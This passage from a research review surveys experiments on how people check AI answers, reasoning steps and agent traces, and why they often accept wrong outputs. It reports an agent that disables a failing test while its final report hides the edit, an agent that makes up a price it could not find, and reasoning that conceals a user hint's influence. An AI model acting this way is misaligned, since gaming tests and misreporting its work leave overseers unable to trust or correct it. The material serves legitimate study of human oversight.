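Kim and colleagues' experiment also comes closest to isolating the effect of giving people grounds to check an answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. The other nine explanations were consistent. All 12 were fluent paragraphs that ChatGPT had written under the same length limit. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

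The researchers didn't plant these contradictions, so the gap could partly reflect the three questions involved. But I find it odd that people accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation.

An explanation that disproved the answer was therefore barely better than no explanation. Checking the answer required only rough division, but participants earned the same fee whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to check.

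*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that explaining the AI's uncertainty could draw attention to contradictions like these. Kim and colleagues propose having software look for and highlight them. Either method would show people where to look, as the red message about the apartment with three bathrooms did.

### Reading passages instead

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested the benefits and drawbacks of reading an explanation instead of the evidence. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. A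 fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

| Display | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. However, the overreliance rate with explanations was 65%. With only 16 people per group, the exact figures are uncertain.

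The passages came to about 1,900 words per claim, which would take around eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. People who had both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the passages, so both groups must have skimmed. When ChatGPT was wrong, the group with both did no better than the passages group, and possibly worse, so the time people spend with the evidence is a poor measure of how carefully they check it.

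None of these experiments isolates the effect of reading time. Si and colleagues measured reading time, but their displays also differed in content and in whether they included a verdict. A cleaner test would give all participants the same text but vary the time limit.

The results for ChatGPT itself are outdated, since it ran on GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023 and was right on 78% of the claims, even with the passages supplied. People's reactions to it may be less dated. Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong, so explanations give higher overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 98% of the time, they would score 86% with explanations and 78.5% with passages, but with explanations they would still accept 65%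 of the AI's errors.

A better model's errors might also be harder to catch. When people correctly rejected one of ChatGPT's explanations in 2023, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, and a better model probably does that less often.

The newer comparison by Irons and colleagues, described earlier, also found more overreliance with explanations than with passages. People trusted the AI explanation about as much as the passages or the full article, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more when they saw the explanation (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the passages and 4.1 for the full article). This is what one would expect if people took the explanation as a sign that the answer was good.

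### Arguments for and against

In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but their accuracy fell by 14 points when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation would have been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated that he ranks third, while its opposing argument put him fifth. Readers can see from this disagreement which fact to look up, but if they can't look it up, they have to guess which argument is better.

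In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for them to solve. Twenty-five people saw each type of display. Judging from the published averages, people accepted 53% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an explanation in its favour, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. For right answers, the figures were 61%, 75% and 68%. Displaying reasoning steps also made people accept more answers.

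The researchers conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The averages suggest this, but people made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers with each display, so differences of six or eleven points could be due to chance.

### A more encouraging result

In one recent experiment, explanations helped people accept ChatGPT-5's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that it got six right. People who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. People who also saw its explanations agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. They got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI. Nobody worked without the AI,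 so the experiment can't establish complementary performance, in which people and AI together do better than either alone.

This contrasts with the earlier LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. People corrected 36.2% of the wrong answers even when Cohen and colleagues reused some of that experiment's human-written explanations.

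The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one version, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37% alone, 50% after seeing the answer and 49% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. Because they saw the answer first, this is fairly clean evidence that an explanation can raise confidence without helping people check the answer.

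The difference could arise because the LSAT explanations are easier to verify. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the short text of an LSAT question, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to match to the shapes. But other things also differed, including the models that wrote the explanations, and nobody measured how long a check took in either task. The LSAT result is also based on 20 people per display, with four wrong answers each. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrected errors and overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

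### From chatbot answers to agent traces

All of these experiments used single answers, mostly with explanations shorter than 200 words, and the newest models in them date from 2025. An agent's trace can run to thousands of lines. People seem likely to treat length as a sign of quality there too, because few will read a trace that long and its length can look like diligence. This is an extrapolation from ratings of short answers, since no participant saw a trace of that size.

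Evidence that an answer needs checking may be harder to use in a trace. In the Brazil example, the answer and the figures that disproved it were in the same paragraph, and most people who saw a contradiction of this kind still accepted the answer. In the earlier example of the agent fixing tests, the line that disabled the failing test was hundreds of lines away from the final report. A reader would have to remember that line when reading the report, or know to search for it.

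## Experiments on displayed reasoning steps

Many language models write out *reasoning steps*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. In most experiments on these steps, researchers tell participants to look for errors. These experiments measure how well people check, but provide little evidence of how often people would check without being asked.

### One solution in four formats

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 undergraduates four- to seven-step solutions to school arithmetic problems. One problem was to find the area of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

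One group read the steps as ordinary paragraphs. A second saw them one at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. A third saw them as simplified code, and a fourth saw a graph linking each number to the numbers calculated from it. The three interactive formats also showed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the steps, and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
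|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time could be due to chance.

The mix of solutions makes the first column hard to interpret. Of the 500 solutions, 450 contained a planted error, and each participant saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one. Someone who called every solution wrong would score 90%, higher than the average for any format, so a format could raise accuracy just by making people more suspicious. The 85.6% is overall accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls it an error detection rate.

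The averages limit how much suspicion can explain. If people with plain text never raised a false alarm, they detected 70.6% of the errors. If they always called the correct solution wrong, they detected 81.7%. For the graph, the figures are 84.0% and 95.1%, so people with the graph found more errors even on the least favourable assumption. The ranges for the other two interactive formats overlap with the range for plain text, but people in those groups were also better at locating the wrong step, which suspicion alone wouldn't explain.

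The experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms, since each format's rate comes from only about 31 judgements. That rate matters a lot when the AI is more reliable. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a display that raises the false alarm rate by two percentage points makes people reject about as many extra right answers as there are wrong ones to catch. People who find an error in almost every solution also have good reason to keep looking, which they may not have after reading fifty sound ones. Zhou and colleagues used mostly flawed solutions to keep sessions short, because a balanced test of their nine error types would have needed 18 solutions per person.

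The interactive formats seem to have raised the detection rate without much changing the effort needed to check. It isn't clear which feature was responsible. The summary of the problem's numbers may have helped as much as the graph, but nobody tested it separately. A minute is also long enough for many undergraduates to solve such a problem themselves, so some may have compared the AI's answer with their own.

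### Plain steps do best

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found nearly the opposite result. Fifty students looked for errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and reading problems. Each student saw one problem in six formats, some with a planted error and some without.

| Format | Wrong step located | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
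|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Series of smaller questions | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| General template applied to the problem | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

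The most popular format was one of the worst for locating errors, though it led by only 13 votes to 11. The difference in false alarms between that format and plain steps is only three responses, which could easily be chance. The difference in locating errors is more convincing, though it shrinks a little, to 21 of 24 for plain steps and 12 of 24 for the plan, if the count includes people who missed the error or couldn't say where it was.

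In every format, people noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the flawed solutions, probably because they saw the same problem six times. By the third or fourth version, many must have known the right answer. The random order keeps this from favouring any one format, but the repetition makes 92% far too optimistic for a solution that someone sees once. The solutions were also short, with 3.8 steps on average, so picking a step at random would find the error about a quarter of the time.

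The formats therefore differed mainly in whether people could find the error once they knew it was there. Knowing which step is wrong makes the error easier to fix, because people can ask the AI to correct that step instead of redoing the work or sending it back with a vague complaint.

Participants also disagreed about which step mattered most. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means full agreement. This is a problem for any display that shows only the important steps, because readers may not agree on which ones those are.

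### Why the two studies differ

"Plain" means different things in the two studies. Zhou and colleagues' plain text came in paragraphs, while Lim and colleagues split every format into separate steps. Lim and colleagues' plain format therefore already had one of the advantages of Zhou and colleagues' interactive text.

The studies also differed in their alternatives to plain text. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to trace each number back to the problem. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve the problem again in each format, which could add a plan or a template for people to read before the calculations. Structure may help when it makes a step easier to compare with the problem, but hinder when it adds more text around the step.

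This explanation fits the idea of verification cost, but it was proposed after the results were known, and neither study tested it. The planted errors may also have been harder to locate in some formats. For example, if a plan contains a wrong number and the solution repeats it, a reader could reasonably identify either step as the error. A better experiment would use equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and give everyone the same numbered steps, adding a plan for one group and colour coding for another.

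### Making the steps easier to use

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to make each reasoning step checkable on its own. Each step included its goal, assumptions and result, and users could click to highlight the earlier steps it depended on. Eighty online participants each judged four arithmetic solutions from Llama 3.3, two right and two wrong. The mistakes were the model's own, so they may have been more realistic than planted ones.

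People found the new format easier to use than ordinary reasoning steps (6.09 out of 7 compared with 5.69) and more useful (5.83 compared with 5.43). But they judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people with ordinary steps. Someone who accepted every solution would have scored 50%. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format identified at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary steps. These differences could be due to chance, but they are not evidence that the format helped people judge the solutions.

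Schröppel suggests that the new format's length may have cancelled out its benefits. Solutions in the new format were about three times as long because each step repeated the context it needed. This may have made each step easier to check but the whole solution harder. The two groups also read different solutions, so one group's errors may have been harder to find.

In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) shortened the reasoning instead. They had another model group DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning into phases, each with a one-sentence summary. Users could click a phase to see its parts, then click again to read the original text. This is similar to a collapsed display of an agent's trace. Each of the eighteen participants used the raw text and two versions of the summaries, with a different problem each time.

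The summaries made the reasoning less tiring to follow. The median workload rating fell from 20.5 out of 100 with the raw text to 12.5 with one version of the summaries, and people tended to describe the model's strategy better. But they weren't significantly faster or any better at judging whether the answer was right. With the raw text, 17 of 18 people judged it correctly, compared with 17 and 16 with the summaries.

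The problems were too easy to show an improvement. In one, Natalia sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold in total. Anyone can check the answer without reading the reasoning, so the study can't show whether the summaries would hide an important error or help people find it.

Only a small part of a reasoning trace may be worth reading. In the hair clip problem, 65% of the steps were for checking and refining an earlier answer, as were 88% in a reading comprehension problem. Some participants realised how much the model was repeating itself only when they saw the summaries. Traces can be far longer for harder problems. Felder and colleagues cite an average of over 15,000 tokens (word fragments) for one small reasoning model on mathematical questions.

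Software could also point out the steps that look wrong. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares factual claims with web sources, tests whether conclusions follow from their premises, and marks suspicious sentences in red. On 13 long traces, it caught 80% of the wrong sentences on average, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong.

Checking only the marked sentences may still save work. Those traces had about 90 checkable sentences each. If five were wrong, a tool with these averages would mark about 13 sentences and catch four of the errors. The reader would check 13 sentences instead of 90, but would probably miss the fifth error if they trusted the unmarked ones. Sixteen participants tried the tool and rated it highly, but the researchers didn't test whether participants found more errors with it than with plain text.

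### Missing steps are harder to notice

The kind of error also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and its accompanying text was morally acceptable. The AI's reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or a made-up detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

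| Reasoning | Reported an error | Missed the error but gave high agreement or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

People reported missing steps only 24 percentage points more often than they raised false alarms about sound reasoning. A careful reader can find a contradiction or a made-up detail in the text, but has to know what should have been there to notice a missing step.

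Some of the omissions may not have been real errors. If the reasoning skips an obvious premise, such as that hitting people hurts them, a reader can fill it in and see nothing wrong. Moral judgements also have no answer key, so the results may not carry over to arithmetic or code. However, each person saw only one item, so they couldn't learn from earlier items what kind of flaw to expect.

Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read sound reasoning, with averages of 4.08 and 4.21 out of 7. Those who spotted the error averaged 3.30. Finding an error may have lowered their agreement, or they may have looked harder for one because they already disagreed.

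People also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded more confident. They reported errors in 50.4% of cases when it used hedges such as "might", 47.0% when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". These averages are too low to cover only the flawed reasoning, so they apparently include the sound reasoning too, and part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also made people miss real errors. The words added no evidence and took almost no time to read, so the effect looks more like persuasion than a change in the effort of checking.

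Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models produced without planted flaws and found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of cases, more often than any other error. These figures come from an AI judge, and what counts as a missing step depends heavily on the instructions. When the researchers tested AI checkers, the checkers caught 31% of planted omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error. They raised false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning with either prompt. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

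People might also do better with a list of what to look for, although the experiment didn't test this. For coding agents, the list could include whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit, because a programmer won't find a suspicious line if the agent never ran them.

### Did these steps produce the answer?

Someone who reads every step correctly may still misunderstand how the model reached its answer. Reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what influenced the answer. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that they think the answer is B. The model switches from C to B but writes only about the subject matter. Its reasoning is unfaithful because it leaves out the user's suggestion, which caused the switch.

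In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether models' displayed reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. The test covered 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions, with added hints such as the user's opinion. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Young cites an earlier evaluation by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

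These percentages depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. He also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. A keyword search is crude, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an interface showing only the final answer will often hide a hint's influence.

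Readers also struggle to tell how one step led to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from a model's reasoning to see whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to choose, from four options, the sentence whose removal had changed the later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

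In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that changed this line when removed was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the obvious guess is the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem. The test is strict, because the model might have stated the same fact a line later. It shows that people are bad at predicting what the model will write next, which is a different skill from checking whether 60 metres is right.

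Other research shows that parts of the reasoning do affect the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), models answered questions using supporting documents. For two of the models, the last line of the reasoning alone kept accuracy within two percentage points of that achieved with the full reasoning. When the researchers inserted a wrong conclusion, the models repeated it in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, even though they had all the evidence.

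But many errors in the reasoning steps don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps supported the final answer and found that most wrong steps weren't among them, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Models can also give a correct answer without showing the steps needed to reach it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 80 correct answers to counting problems larger than the models could normally handle. In 30 of them, the visible reasoning showed no actual counting.

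### When faithfulness matters

If readers can check the displayed steps themselves, the steps don't need to be faithful to how the model reached its answer. If the starting facts are true, each step follows and nothing is missing, the answer is right. In the bathroom problem, anyone can confirm that ten six-inch tiles make 5 feet, twenty make 10 feet, and the area is 50 square feet, even if the model got the answer some other way and wrote the steps afterwards. Likewise, in the maze, a legal path to the exit was a correct answer regardless of how the AI had found it.

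An error in a displayed step may not affect the final answer, because the model may have abandoned that step later. It makes more sense to check the steps that the final answer depends on. For long traces, a clean solution written at the end could be easier to check than the exploratory text before it, as long as it includes all of those steps.

Faithfulness matters more when people can't test the steps but use them to judge how the AI reached its decision. Suppose a doctor mentions the diagnosis she suspects, and the AI agrees and lists several medical reasons. If it would have agreed with any diagnosis she mentioned, it hasn't given her an independent second opinion, even if every reason on the list is true. Reading the list more carefully may not reveal this. She could check by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning her suspicion, which might take a minute.

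Whether a model shows its steps also matters when people use one answer to decide how much to trust the next. If a model gives the right count for a list without showing any counting, that is weak evidence that it can count the next list.

Checking the steps against outside evidence, where it exists, is safer than relying on the model's account of itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls for interfaces that make this comparison easier. An agent's trace often contains such evidence. In the failing-tests example, the agent might describe step 9 as "cleaning up the test file", but the recorded edit would still show the instruction to skip a test.

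## Experiments with people reviewing agent traces

A reviewer can use a record of what an agent did to catch a misleading description, but only by comparing the two. In a session run by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant using the web agent Magentic-UI added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the cart in the browser held only two.

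The team ran three studies, and the session was part of the first, which looked at how people check an ordinary trace. The second compared three ways of summarising a trace, and the third tested a redesigned display. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

### A price the agent made up

Participants in the earliest study ran three tasks at once, because people often do something else while an agent works. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. One task was to calculate how much a family with children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits.

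Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. A $5 error in the youth price changes the result by at least $20, but the result still looks like a normal saving, and the arithmetic can be correct.

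The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they were watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted to handle it differently. The researchers marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so strict marking doesn't explain the ten failures.

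The agent did better on the other tasks. It got one of nine pizza orders wrong and failed in five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, it hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section, and, as with missing reasoning steps, nothing in the trace alerted readers to the omission.

Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, and others opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants also found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after looking away.

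The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so ten out of twelve isn't a typical failure rate for agents. All participants also saw the same display, so the study can't show whether a shorter or longer trace would have helped.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

The next study also had twelve participants, eight of them from the earlier one. They judged finished runs, with one of three kinds of summary next to the full trace. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a short written justification with citations that opened screenshots of the evidence. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes wouldn't bring guests.

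| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks. The remaining share of wrong outputs, 61% for the flowchart, is therefore an upper limit on overreliance. The times include thinking aloud and writing down answers.

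When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". For the aquarium question, a sensible approach is to open the website, find the prices, multiply by the number of visits and compare the totals. An agent that makes up one of the prices follows the same process. The flowchart shows that the agent looked for prices, but its mistake was making one up when it couldn't find it.

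Looking at the agent's process helped people notice missing steps. In a task about hiking reviews, one participant realised that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A process summary can therefore be useful when the agent's plan was bad, but it can mislead people when the agent carried out a good plan badly.

The specification's lead is weak evidence, though. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification tasks may simply have been easier to find. The difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 could also be due to chance. Participants opened the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, partly because the specification seemed disconnected from what the agent had done. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra reading, in which case a clearer specification could lose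 part of its advantage by making participants less likely to open the trace.

### A checklist linked to the trace

In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement and assumption linked to highlighted text and screenshots, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met each requirement. They compared this display with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, which included all its text and screenshots.

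Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong outputs with each display. GPT-5 produced the runs. Every task appeared equally often with each display, which removed the earlier problem of unequal tasks. The table includes counts calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong outputs detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
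| Right outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Seconds to detect an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a right output (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The checklist didn't help people detect more errors. Overreliance was 46% with both displays, and accuracy rose slightly only because people with the checklist accepted two correct outputs that people with the ordinary trace had rejected.

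People who found an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the checklist. The effect is medium-sized (*g* = −0.65), but its 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with a large time saving, no saving, or a slight delay.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but with the checklist they were about equally confident in both. Feeling unsure was therefore a useful warning to look again with the ordinary trace, but not with the checklist. The increase in confidence about wrong answers is uncertain too, because it is based on only 11 missed errors per display and the interval barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88).

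### Why easier navigation didn't catch more errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks raised people's confidence, but they didn't test a checklist without them. The researchers added the marks by hand based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a check mark even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. A reader could easily mistake the mark for the result of an inspection. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" because of the check mark.

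The links were also limited to the evidence the agent had used. If the agent stopped searching too early, every link could work while the answer was still incomplete. Participants said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been thorough. Many checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed a mistake elsewhere.

The checklist therefore seems to have made checking easier without raising the detection rate, much like the AI explanation that Irons and colleagues tested. The checklist may also have led people to think the agent was more likely to be right.

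Free access to a web browser could also have hidden a real difference. Many participants used it to do the task themselves, which makes people depend much less on the trace. Several said they wouldn't put in this much effort in everyday life. If people skip that work, the checklist could be more helpful or more misleading than it was in the study.

The disappointing result may also mean that the specification was never as good as it looked. Its 65% came from the study with unequal tasks, where people took almost nine minutes per output. In the last study they had a soft limit of five minutes, and the comparison display and the model had also changed, so it isn't possible to say how much of the apparent decline came from fairer tasks.

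Other new interfaces have also made people more comfortable with agents. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 people compared a console showing the state of a task with supervision through conversation. They trusted the console more (an average rating of 5.54, compared with 4.36), but that doesn't show that they caught more errors with it.

### Checking plans and approving steps

People can also oversee an agent before it has finished. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, plan with the agent and monitor it as it works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, acknowledge that watching in real time can catch mistakes early, but argue that agents often produce information faster than people can follow it.

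*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two kinds of early involvement with 248 online workers. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or change each action, and others could do both or neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and carried out six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights, in a simulation.

Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging when to trust the agent. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly when people couldn't intervene and 56% when they could edit the plan and control each action, a difference that could easily be chance. Involvement took more mental effort and left people less confident.

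The averages hide some large differences between tasks:

- **Setting alarms:** The agent's plan was already perfect. The success rate was 95% when people couldn't intervene and 75% when they could only edit the plan.
- **Exchanging currency:** The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. It therefore always missed a transaction unless someone fixed the plan. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it. Being able to edit raised the success rate from zero to only 10% to 13%.
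- **Planning a trip:** The plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan.

The trip result is discouraging for displays that show every step. More than three quarters of the people who were asked to approve the wrong choice, or could correct it, still ended up with a wrong result. They weren't passive, since 114 of the 124 people who could change actions did so at least once.

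The currency plan is another process that looked reasonable. But the study's measure of trust overstates the problem in some other tasks, because it counts trusting any imperfect plan as a mistake. When the task was a credit card payment, the agent succeeded 78% of the time with an imperfect plan and without help, so trusting that plan was often justified.

GPT-3.5-turbo is also far behind current models. A better agent would make fewer mistakes for people to fix and write more good plans that they could make worse. Having people approve every step could therefore become less useful as agents improve, unless the remaining mistakes are much more harmful.

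*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an Excel agent that pauses only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. The team chose these stopping points because people in early interviews found that too many small steps disrupted their work, while large steps were hard to check. Under a similar rule, the agent fixing date tests would not pause for searches or file reading, but would pause at both edits, including the one that disabled a test.

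Sixteen people used Pista and an ordinary agent, and the researchers report that Pista helped them catch errors that a later review would have missed. But Pista also let people ask questions, edit individual steps and compare alternatives. The study tested these features together with the pauses, so the pauses may not be responsible for the benefit.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

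Watching an agent can protect people from mistakes they would make alone. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate users, such as pre-ticked boxes. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing another eight. They could approve what the agent was doing by letting the recording continue, or object by skipping it.

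Averaged across the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for harmful default settings and from 45% to 82% for trick questions. The paper describes supervision as better in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Only about ten people contributed to each figure.

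Some of the gain may be due to Operator itself. The researchers chose it because it had avoided the most dark patterns without supervision, so participants could do well just by letting it continue. Participants also often stopped the recording as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't noticed it. Stopping is sensible when the alternative is sharing personal data, but it leaves the task unfinished.

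The participants also paid less attention to the rest of the page. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. One said of the available products, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions in the browser, and some missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

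A detailed trace could have the same drawback. It draws attention to what the agent did, while the important information may be on a page the agent never opened or in an option it ignored. The difference between 66% and 59% is small, but the participants' descriptions make this explanation plausible.

### Checking the work of coding agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how people check code from an agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was right, in two it visibly failed the provided checks, and in two it passed those checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

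Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent a question.

In one task, the agent's code had to calculate how much a customer owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. A better test is to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. The table shows where people's checks fell short when a defect remained.

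| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Used only the compulsory check or general checks | 29 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

The code was in the editor the whole time, and anyone who read it carefully could also have found the defect, so displaying the relevant evidence wasn't enough. Knowledge seems to have mattered more, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

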